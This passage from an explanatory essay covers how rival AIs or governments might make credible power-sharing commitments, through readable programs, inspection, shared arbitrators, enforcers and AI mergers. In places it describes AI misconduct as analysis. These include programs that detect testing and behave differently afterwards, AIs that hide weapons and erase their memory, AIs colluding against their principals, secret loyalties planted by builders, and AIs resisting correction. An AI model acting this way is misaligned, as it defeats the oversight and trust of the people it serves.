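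But if B's programmer adds even a blank line, the two programs no longer match and A's CliqueBot defects, although they would otherwise behave identically. Programs that rivals had written separately would almost never match.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a program that searches all mathematical proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. Because its system of logic proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that will defect against it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that DupocBot also cooperates with a very broad class of other programs.

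Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each has to prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. If the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot" has a short enough proof, DupocBot's search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate, which makes the sentence true. DupocBot's system of logic can therefore prove from the code that *if* the sentence has a proof, it is true. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and both DupocBots find it and cooperate.

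A more trusting program, CupodBot, does worse. It cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. When it meets a copy of itself, the same logic produces a proof that the copy will defect, so both defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed that CupodBot cooperates and gets 0 because DupocBot defects.

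Readable programs can also enforce unequal deals. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general result that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The parties still have to choose among these outcomes. In one such outcome, A's program defects half the time while B's always cooperates, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. If B submitted a different program, A's could always defect, which would leave B with at most 1.

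Proving things about ordinary programs is much harder than proving them about DupocBot. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three ignored it and played at random. Glass instead had each player write in plain English when it would split a sum of money and when it would keep everything. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 then read both documents and decided what each strategy implied. Of nine strategies, the best scorer shared with anyone who would share with it, and the worst never shared. Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can handle a reworded strategy, but it can misread a cooperative strategy as hostile.

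### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models could read and write such programs. They first gave models 239 programs for playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84 per cent when nearly every name in the code was scrambled. These scores are good evidence that the models followed the logic, and newer models would presumably do better. But even o4-mini's better score meant misjudging about one program in eight, an error rate that a party to a real deal could hardly accept.

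They then had agents running on the Chinese model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs as in the table above. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive whenever it helped. Each pairing played ten matches of ten stages each. At every stage, both agents wrote a program and the programs played ten rounds. The agents could study the opponent's last program before writing their next one. They also played the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and can take coins that are worth more to the other player.

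The deceptive agents tried more tricks but did not score much better than their opponents. Honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score always won.

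The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents mostly stopped reading code and settled on simple rules based on the opponent's past moves. So when the same players meet repeatedly, a record of past behaviour may be more useful than the code. The record would be less useful to rivals who fear a single decisive betrayal, because it would look perfect until the betrayal happened.

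### How much do they have to see?

Real rivals would probably see only part of each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight fixed programs, including CupodBot, DupocBot (a more flexible variant of CliqueBot), and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They used slightly different payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program received a signal that could narrow down which of the eight it was facing. The signal's *transparency* ran from 0, when it revealed nothing, to 1, when it identified the opponent exactly. They also varied the programs' *caution*, which is the probability a program must assign to its opponent being worth cooperating with before it cooperates.

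Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, the only stable outcome was for everyone to defect. At a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when signals were based on how the programs behaved, and 0.07 was enough when they were based on how similar the programs' code looked. Fully cautious programs needed complete transparency.

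These exact thresholds depend partly on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The results are encouraging for rivals that can tolerate some doubt, but a party that stood to lose half a territory might well be too cautious for partial transparency to help.

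### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Readable code is one of several ways to give self-interested players a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four others, using more than 50,000 decisions by six language models. The models were told to maximise their own points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off.

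Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and remembered the last three rounds. With the payoffs in the table above, two players who always cooperate can expect 15 points each over an average of five rounds. A player who defects from the first round, against an opponent who then never cooperates again, can expect 9 points, with 5 from the first round and 1 from each later round. Under *reputation*, players met new partners each round and could see what those partners had done before. In one version, they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.

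A *mediator* is a third party that publishes its plan in advance and moves for every player who lets it. It can therefore cooperate when all players use it and defect otherwise. A *contract* makes players pay each other depending on what they do. The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, and voted on which to use.

In the table, 0 means everyone defected and 100 means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the level of cooperation after 1,000 steps of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

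| | Mixed group of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory, all of these methods can support full cooperation among rational players, so the low scores for reputation reflect how the models reasoned. The models cooperated less when they had extra information about earlier partners. The results after selection are more relevant to power-sharing, since a party strong enough to bargain over the world would be unlikely to play badly for long.

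The experiment guaranteed that the mediator's moves were carried out and the contract payments were collected. Rivals outside a laboratory would lack that guarantee. Autonomous AI agents would have to create their own enforcer, perhaps by merging into one AI or building an arbitrator. Repetition needs no enforcer, but it works only if the players expect to meet again. Leskelä adds in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that when the stakes rise over time, even an untrustworthy agent has reason to be honest while they are low. Its good record is then weak evidence of what it will do once it can wipe out its partners.

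### Why reading a rival may not be enough

DupocBot fits on a few lines, but today's leading AIs are neural networks, made of billions of numbers adjusted by training. Someone can have all those numbers without understanding them. Leskelä points out that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still cannot explain most of its behaviour. If advanced AIs are as hard to understand, they may be able to copy each other's files without knowing what the other will do.

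A more capable AI might eventually redesign itself so that others could understand it, because an AI that can prove its intentions can make deals that others cannot. Leskelä suggests that early AIs might therefore be poor at making credible promises, although very capable in other ways, and that their successors might be much better at it. This would be unfortunate for power-sharing if the early AIs make the most important bargains.

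Even a perfectly readable AI might have hidden a weapon before anyone inspected it, or started another AI with instructions to attack in ten years. Its code could then contain a sincere but worthless promise of peace. If it had also erased its memory of what it did, questioning it would not help. An inspector would have to search the world as well as the AI, which could be extremely expensive.

People may also understand each other better than AIs from different companies would. All humans share an evolutionary history and are used to judging each other's intentions. Leskelä thinks that AIs trained separately and in different ways might lack such common ground. Copies of one AI would understand each other more easily, but the most dangerous rivals are unlikely to be copies. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the three AIs that divide up space come from three competing companies. If two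 strangers both trusted another AI, it could vouch for each to the other, but both would then depend on its honesty.

Finally, the code that an AI shows has to be the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both defect. Testing a program does not solve this if the program can detect when it is being tested, because it can behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

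To check that a rival is running the code it has shown, an AI would need access to the rival's data centres. It could record their inputs and outputs, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, and run the same inputs through the code it had received. If the outputs did not match, the AI would know that the rival was running different code. But this check covers only the sites the AI knows about, and it has to continue for as long as the deal does, because the rival could switch code at any time. So AIs would need inspectors much as governments do, and would have just as much trouble with hidden sites.

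Showing the real code to a rival is also risky. All copies of an AI probably share the same weaknesses, so the rival may learn how to defeat them all by studying one. Japan had a similar problem in 1904, when revealing its plan of attack to Russia would have helped Russia defend against it.

### Promises to do harm

An agent that can make its promises believable can do the same for its threats. In the earlier example, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize than fight. Suppose A shows B code that will start a war unless A gets 0.69. B should give in, because it would then keep 0.31, slightly more than the 0.3 it could expect from fighting. Without the code, B might have doubted that A would fight over the difference between 0.60 and 0.69.

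B could do the same and commit to fighting unless A accepts 0.51. If both commit before seeing the other's code, they go to war, even though each demand was within the bargaining range. Better ways to commit might make promises believable, but they might also lead each side to rush to commit first.

Leskelä gives a reason to think that inspection would help threats less than promises. If checking an agent's intentions takes a lot of effort from both sides, the target of a threat can refuse to check. Similarly, a kidnapper cannot hire a lawyer to draw up a binding contract to kill the hostages. Refusing would protect the target less if the rivals already inspected each other's code under a power-sharing deal, because refusing could break the deal.

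Simple machines are the exception because they are easy to understand. One example is a device that launches missiles when its sensors detect an attack, and the Soviet Union appears to have built something close to this. Leskelä notes that such devices are much better suited to threats of destruction than to complicated agreements. They also react badly to events their designers did not foresee.

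### What a government could borrow

Some government institutions already work a little like programs, although a government cannot publish its president's decision-making as code. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and national constitutions among the devices players can use to commit themselves. Many treaties take effect only once every party has ratified the same text, which is roughly CliqueBot's rule. A government with aligned AI could write much more detailed conditions than a parliament could, and have its AI check whether the other side's laws, budgets and military orders met them.

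Governments could also hand part of a deal to a program that both sides can read. It could, for example, release money or chips to each government only after inspectors had confirmed the latest stage of disarmament. A short program with one narrow job avoids most of the difficulty of reading neural networks. It can still go wrong if the inspectors' reports are false, and it can do little about a government that would rather have the weapons than the money.

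A bolder option is *strategic delegation*, the economists' term for appointing someone whose goals differ slightly from your own. A company might appoint a manager whose only job is to keep it in the market, so that rivals expect a fight even when fighting would be unprofitable. A government could likewise appoint an AI that cared about keeping the deal for its own sake, and let its partner watch the AI being trained. Leskelä doubts that this would solve the problem by itself, because an AI capable of enforcing a complicated deal might be as hard to read as the government that appointed it.

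Governments would also be letting their AIs study each other closely. Duclaux and colleagues examined transparency partly because they worry that AIs could collude against the people they are supposed to serve. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Deep-2 colludes in this way to trade away China's future without Beijing's knowledge. Such a deal would be easier the better the AIs could read each other, so a government would need to be confident that its own AI was aligned before it allowed mutual inspection.

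An irreversible commitment is the hardest tool to borrow. If a government's AI is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down, the government can order it to abandon the deal, so the partner is again relying on the government's promise. If nobody can overrule the AI, the promise is much stronger, but the AI then controls that part of the deal, and the people who put it in charge may regret it when circumstances change.

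A government could compromise by keeping the power to overrule its AI but making its use slow and visible. Perhaps the order would need approval from both the president and parliament, and would take effect only 90 days after the partner was notified. B could accept this if A could not raise its chance of winning a war by more than 0.2 in those 90 days, since 0.2 is the surplus that peace saves in the running example. If AI allowed a larger gain in that time, the notice period would have to be shorter, or B would have reason to attack as soon as the notice arrived.

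## Building one shared AI to hold or enforce the bargain

Rivals who cannot trust each other's AIs could build a new one together and put it in charge of the deal. The closest precedent is probably a joint court. Britain and France let the king of Spain name the president of their court in the New Hebrides, but he had to choose someone who already had opinions and loyalties. The builders of a shared AI could try to choose its goals, and both sides could watch them do it.

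The rivals would have to decide how much to hand over to the shared AI. An *arbitrator* only judges whether promises are sincere. An *enforcer* can also punish whoever breaks them. In a *merger*, two or more AIs give everything they have to a new AI that pursues a weighted mix of their aims, and then cease to exist separately.

### An arbitrator that only checks promises

AIs of similar ability may be unable to read each other, but a system with far more computing power might be able to read them all. Leskelä suggests several AIs could build such a system jointly. If they were about equally capable, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it. Even AIs with very different ideas about how to run a society might accept the system as an arbitrator, because it would not impose any laws on them. They would only have to expect that being able to make believable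 promises would do them more good than harm. Leskelä hopes the builders could also stop parties from using the system to make threats believable.

Nobody knows how much more capable than the parties an arbitrator would have to be. People have billions of neurons and still don't fully understand the worm with 302, so even a huge advantage might not be enough. An arbitrator would therefore probably have to work partly like a detective, looking into an AI's origins and history and watching for small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would also have to grow as the parties grew, using resources they supplied. In the running example, peace saves 0.2 of the prize, so A and B would never give up more than that for an arbitrator. Leskelä worries that the gains may not make up for the resources used, but adds that the parties might need an arbitrator only during an unstable early period, until they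 had made their most valuable commitments.

An arbitrator would help governments less than it would help AIs. Suppose again that A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.9. The arbitrator might correctly report that A's president intends to keep the present division. B would still have reason to worry, because the president could reconsider or lose the next election. If A were an AI that had fixed its own future conduct, the same report would be much more reassuring.

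### An enforcer with its own weapons

If A is a government, B can be reassured only by something that changes what A would gain by attacking. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that people or institutions with serious disagreements could together design an AI that embodies a compromise, then give it enough military power to enforce that compromise. They think this could solve commitment problems. Consensus-1, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, is such an enforcer.

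The enforcer need not be stronger than A. After A's rise, war is worth 0.8 to A, while the deal gives it 0.6. If the enforcer would side with B in a war and cut A's chance of winning to just under 0.7, war would be worth slightly less than 0.6 to A, so A would do better to keep the deal. But A might try to destroy a weaker enforcer before attacking B, and if A kept growing, the enforcer would have to grow too.

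An enforcer that could defeat everyone would not have this problem. But Leskelä points out that a world with such an enforcer no longer really has several independent powers. A and B would keep their shares only because the enforcer let them.

Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant AI institution could leave people alone in most respects. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving for parts of space beyond its reach. They are less sure whether it would have to prevent hacking, since an attack on one very centralised system might cause damage worldwide.

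They also point out that the builders could design such an institution to last a few decades at first and extend it as they learned more. That would appeal to cautious governments, but an expiry date would bring back the original problem. If A expected to be much stronger when the enforcer shut down, A would refuse to renew the deal on the old terms, and B would have reason to spend the intervening decades preparing for war.

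### Trading or merging

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company bears additional *agency costs* for as long as it exists. These are the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

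Dai argues that two AIs could merge by building another AI to maximise a weighted average of their *utility functions*, which assign higher numbers to outcomes an agent prefers more. They would then transfer all their information and property to the new AI. They would have to verify its aims only once, while building it, and Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing rival is running. Since trade between separate AIs would be as costly as ever, Dai suspects that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a *singleton*, a single agent with no rivals.

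Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking essay for April Fools' Day, imagines an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting one that wants thumbtacks. If both know the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could merge into an AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This could be better for both than dividing territory. Suppose one region could yield ten tonnes of paperclips or two of thumbtacks, and another region the reverse. If the AIs split each region in half, each gets six tonnes of what it wants. A merged AI would use each region for the product it yields more of, and make ten tonnes of each. The two AIs could get the same result by swapping land, but they would have to negotiate the swap and guard the new border. A merged AI would also present a united front to any third party.

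The riskiest moment is the handover. Suppose A has 60 units of military force and B has 40, and A hands over everything while B hands over nothing. The builders could prepare for this by programming the new AI to serve A alone until B's contribution arrives, and B alone until A's arrives. A would then still have 60 units on its side against B's 40. If B handed over 30 units and hid 10, its hidden force would face an AI with 90. Holding back a little would gain B little in an ordinary war, but ten units of something like an engineered virus could still do terrible harm, so each side would want to search the other's territory very thoroughly before the handover.

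Dai also considers minds that cannot merge but can change their own aims. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to verify that everyone had done so. Such groups could keep combining until only two were left, and Dai asks who would then act as the third party. Without one, the process might stop there, leaving two hostile blocs. AIs that can merge are better off because both can watch the new AI being built, but they too would have to verify the handover without outside help.

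### Weights and shares

A merged AI needs a *policy*, a plan for what to do in every situation it might face. Rivals designing one together would presumably want its policy to be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off.

The economist John Harsanyi showed what these policies look like when the parties share the same beliefs about the world. In the version that Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of

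*w*ᴀ*U*ᴀ + *w*ʙ*U*ʙ

for some fixed weights *w*ᴀ and *w*ʙ that are not negative and add up to 1. *U*ᴀ and *U*ʙ are the two parties' utility functions.

The reason can be seen on a graph that plots each policy as a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The AI can also choose between two policies at random, which lets it achieve every point on the straight line between them, so the set of achievable points has no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along the set's upper right edge. One can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the rest of the set lies below and to the left of the line. The slope of that line gives the weights.

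A weight of 0.4 does not guarantee 40 per cent of anything. Suppose that the utility of the paperclip AI is simply the fraction *x* of the universe that becomes paperclips, and the utility of the thumbtack AI is the remaining 1 − *x*. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged AI maximises

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*,

which is largest when *x* = 1. It would make nothing but paperclips. With equal weights, it would score 0.5 whatever it made, so the weights would not tell it what to do. The 60–40 mix comes out right if each AI cares less about each further bit of the universe. If their utilities are the logarithms of their shares, for example, 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(1 − *x*) is largest at exactly *x* = 0.6.

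Dai gives a starker example in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another AI has the same utility function for staples. An AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal could foresee this and would refuse to merge. Both might agree to toss a coin, but an AI that only maximises a weighted sum never prefers a coin toss to the better of its two options.

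The builders could avoid this problem by writing the coin toss into the new AI's instructions. The toss could then take place after the handover, when the loser would have nothing left to fight with. This would answer Powell's objection to settling disputes by lottery, which was that the loser would go to war anyway. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) instead suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the set has a curved edge and each pair of weights picks out a single point.

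The parties must also agree on a common scale for their utilities. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, its preferences would stay the same, but it would have ten times as much influence over the joint AI. A would therefore have an incentive to convince B that it cares very strongly about everything.

### When the rivals expect different things

Harsanyi's result requires shared beliefs, which rivals often lack. Dai gives an example in which averaging their beliefs fails. Two AIs find an alien safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Trying one costs a dollar, which would otherwise buy something worth 2 units of utility. The contents are worth 3. Each AI alone would try its combination, because it would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance and expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so it would leave the safe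 shut. Knowing this, the two AIs would refuse to merge.

Critch and Russell propose letting the parties bet on their disagreements. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

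No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is *r*, the robot scores 30*r* by giving her the cake, 30(1 − *r*) by giving it to Bob, and 20 by cutting it in half. It therefore cuts the cake whenever *r* is between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise gives it to the same person whatever the colour. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two of the options tie, but Critch and Russell prove that even then either Alice or Bob would do worse than with the bet.

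They go on to prove a general rule. After the joint AI has made a series of observations *o*, it should choose the action that maximises

*w*ᴀ × *P*ᴀ(*o*) × *E*ᴀ[*U*ᴀ] + *w*ʙ × *P*ʙ(*o*) × *E*ʙ[*U*ʙ].

Here *P*ᴀ(*o*) is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to those observations, and *E*ᴀ[*U*ᴀ] is the utility that A would expect from the action, given its own beliefs and what the AI has seen. The AI thus uses each side's own beliefs to judge what is good for that side. It also shifts weight towards the side that predicted the observations better. If both sides have the same beliefs, *P*ᴀ(*o*) and *P*ʙ(*o*) are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

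Suppose that A and B start with equal weights, and that A thinks a certain event has a 0.9 probability of happening each year while B thinks 0.3. If it happens in the first year, the weights change in the ratio

0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 : 0.15,

or 75 to 25. If it happens three years running, and both regard the years as independent, the ratio becomes 0.9³ : 0.3³ = 27 : 1, or about 96 to 4. If it fails to happen in the first year, the ratio is 0.1 : 0.7, and B's weight rises to 87.5 per cent. Both like this arrangement beforehand. A expects its weight after one year to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. B, using its own probabilities, expects 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875 for itself, which is also about 0.69.

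In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple learning agent on this principle and studied how it behaved in a simple environment.

Human power-sharing rarely works like this. Bosnia's three peoples keep equal numbers of seats in the upper house, whether or not their leaders' predictions come true. Fixed quotas forgo the gains from betting, but they leave each party with a share worth keeping. In the running example, B's weight falls to 4 per cent after three years of bad luck or bad judgement. B could expect 0.3 of the prize from a war, so it might well fight if it still had an army. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on the parties still being willing to uphold them once the bets are settled.

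Shifting weights are therefore safer after a full merger, when the loser no longer has separate forces. Governments that kept their armies could limit the bets so that neither side's share ever fell below what it could expect from fighting. They would lose some of the gains, but the deal would be more likely to last.

The rule leaves much of the bargaining unsolved. Maximising A's utility and ignoring B would also be Pareto-optimal, but B would never sign that. The rule also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If B knew that A had better satellites, it ought to take A's forecast seriously instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that a party might accept a lower weight in return for the other's information, but lists this as a problem for later work, along with how to stop the parties from lying about their beliefs, their aims or how well they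 could do without a deal.

### Why a correctable AI may be unable to merge

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai points out a conflict between merging and human control. A corrigible AI should build only corrigible successors, so it seemingly cannot merge with an AI that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way.

Suppose that A's AI obeys A's government and C is an autonomous AI agent. If A's government can rewrite the merged AI, it can delete C's aims after the merger, so C will refuse to merge. If nobody can rewrite it, A's AI has helped create a successor that A's government cannot correct, which a corrigible AI should not do. Dai concludes more generally that corrigible AIs may be at a competitive disadvantage if merging is an important source of strength.

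Merging could also remove a protection people might otherwise have. Robin Hanson argued that people could live comfortably among much more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replies that AIs which can merge their utility functions won't need such laws to keep the peace.

### Two governments with a key each

Two governments could share an AI and still keep it under human control. At first, each government has its own corrigible AI, which obeys that government. A corrigible AI should not resist if its government tells it to hand its work to a successor with new rules. The governments could therefore build a shared successor that they can correct or shut down only by acting together.

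Such an AI could still reliably guarantee the bargain. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes, so it could prevent revolutions while still letting people vote for a different system. Much would depend on the details of the keys, though.

| Who can change the shared AI? | Can one government use this to break the deal? | Can people repair a fault? |
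|---|---|---|
| Either government alone | Yes | Yes, quickly |
| Only both together | No | Only if both agree |
| Both together, but either can pause it | Possibly, by pausing it and then attacking | Either can stop the harm, but both must agree on the repair |
| Nobody | No | No |

If both governments must agree to repair the AI, they will quickly fix a fault that hurts both of them. A fault that favours one is harder to fix. If the AI misreads the deal and gives A 70% of the disputed revenue instead of 60%, A has no reason to approve a repair. Letting either government pause the AI would help B here, but it would also let A pause the AI just before invading B. The builders could have the AI keep guarding the border during a pause and stop everything else, but then a pause wouldn't help if the fault were in how it guards the border.

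Whoever seized power in one of the countries would get that country's key. Requiring both a president and a parliament to approve any change would make this less dangerous, but would slow down urgent repairs. Two dictators who each held a key could agree to use the AI against their own citizens.

This arrangement is closer to an enforcer than a full merger, because the governments continue to exist, with their own aims and probably some of their own forces. Critch and Russell's theorem does not cover this case. They leave the study of joint AIs whose owners keep active control to future research, and note that in real life owners usually stay around.

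An autonomous AI agent would be unlikely to join on these terms, because two governments with the only keys could vote to take away its share. It might ask for a key of its own, but then people could not correct the shared AI without its consent. So Dai's argument seems right about deals between people and autonomous AIs, but too pessimistic about deals between governments. The argument is also weaker if inspections and contracts can provide most of the benefits of merging AIs, because governments would then lose little by never merging theirs fully.

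Joint keys also require an AI that obeys them. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, is pessimistic about this. It argues that corrigibility is especially difficult to train into an AI and gets harder as AIs become more capable. The researcher Max Harms is more hopeful. He thinks other approaches struggled because they added corrigibility to an AI that also had goals such as improving the world, which gave it reasons to resist being shut down. He would make corrigibility the AI's only goal, but when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. An enforcer would be a difficult first test, because it has to keep a deal even when one of its owners wants to break it.

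### Can the rivals build what they agreed on?

The formulas for merging assume that each AI has a utility function that its builders can copy out and combine with another. Leskelä thinks today's methods make such a function less likely, because they train AIs in large, complicated environments instead of building them from a clear theory of how intelligence works. If an AI's aims consist of thousands of habits of thought, its builders can't simply multiply them by a weight such as 0.6.

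Rivals could still train a new AI to make decisions that both find acceptable. They might show it thousands of disputes and reward it for settling them as agreed. But they could no longer prove that it gave each side the right weight, and would have to judge from its behaviour. It might treat them equally in every test and still favour one side in a situation nobody thought to test. Each side would also be tempted to teach it selectively. Governments would face a further difficulty, because a country's citizens want different things and so it has no single utility function.

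The new AI might also have goals that neither side intended. Finnveden and colleagues think people could probably solve this with enough time and effort, but they wrote in 2023 that humanity knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people. A joint project could make the problem easier. Critch and Russell wanted to make shared AI more attractive partly because rivals racing to build separate military AIs would have less time to make each one safe.

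Whether one shared AI is safer than two separate ones depends on whether AIs can restrain each other. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of producing an AI that turns on its owners, and that failures are independent. If a sound AI can always contain a bad one, two separate AIs lead to disaster only when both fail, a probability of 0.05² = 0.25 per cent. A shared AI, at 5 per cent, would then be 20 times as dangerous. But if a single bad AI is enough to ruin everyone, the risk with two projects is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent, and a shared AI would roughly halve it.

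One of the builders could also sabotage the project by giving the AI a secret loyalty of the kind Forethought describes. Building the AI together protects against this only if the builders are about equally skilled, since a much more skilled one might hide something the other could not find. If the AI were only an arbitrator, the victim would get bad advice but still have its own army, which it would no longer have after a merger. Cautious rivals might therefore build an arbitrator first and give it weapons only after it had judged many disputes well, although a disloyal AI would have good reason to judge fairly until then.

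## Outside enforcers and mutual need

Rivals may not have to build an enforcer if a suitable one already exists. NATO troops policed the peace in Bosnia, for example, and outsiders have backed many other deals. Some rivals keep a deal without any enforcer because each needs what the other produces. Outside enforcement and mutual need both depend on outside conditions that advanced AI could change greatly.

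### Guarantors in 41 civil wars

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, asked why 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Enemies in civil wars often tried to negotiate. They held serious talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars and drafted at least a ceasefire in 16 of those.

Walter attributes this to a commitment problem. States that make peace keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, so if one cheats, the other can fight on much as before. The sides in a civil war, by contrast, have to disband or merge their armies. After that, neither can punish the other for cheating or survive an attack, and disarming in stages only delays that point.

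A guarantor protects both sides until a new government and army are in place. Walter counted any outside promise of protection as a guarantee, from a leader's public pledge to the deployment of 10,000 troops or more. A settlement counted as a success if it ended the war for at least five years.

| | Settled | Did not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, with a guarantor | 6 | 0 |
| Talks, no guarantor | 2 | 9 |
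| No talks | 0 | 24 |

If six of the 17 wars with talks had received guarantees at random, the chance that all six would be among the eight that settled would have been about 1 in 440. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but outside powers might have chosen to guarantee deals that would have held anyway. Walter looked for this in the individual cases. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had already agreed to share power and form a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and the deal collapsed. This fits Walter's theory, though Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the deal to fail.

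The two settlements without a guarantor were in Colombia and Yemen. Neither side in those wars had an organised army of its own that could launch a surprise attack, so making peace did not expose either side in the same way.

Guarantors did not have to be neutral. In Zimbabwe in 1979, white settlers were reassured that Britain seemed to favour them, while about 1,200 Commonwealth troops protected the black rebels where they assembled to disarm. According to Walter, a guarantor needs its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish either side, and some visible sign that it will use that force.

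Detailed power-sharing terms also reduced the outside force required. Sudan's 1972 settlement gave the south its own government and half of the army command there, and it needed no outside guarantee beyond a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor. Lebanon's much vaguer 1958 deal came with 14,000 American troops. But five years is a short time over which to judge a settlement, and Sudan was at war again by 1983.

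Later studies disagree about how forceful a guarantee has to be. *External intervention in civil wars* (2022), a King's College London thesis, finds that troops with a mandate to intervene are more effective than a promise. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. Nicaragua, one of Walter's six successes, had only 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers. Six cases are too few to establish how much force a guarantee needs.

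### When the strongest powers share control

Walter's guarantors were strong enough to punish the parties they protected. If the United States and China shared control of advanced AI, no third country could do that to either of them.

They would badly need a guarantor only if the deal left them as exposed as a rebel army that has handed in its weapons. If both kept their forces and their AI, they could use the methods Walter lists for states, such as inspections, alliances, buffer zones and the threat of retaliation. A deal to switch off most of their AI chips would be closer to disarmament, because a side that secretly kept its chips running might win before the other could restart its own.

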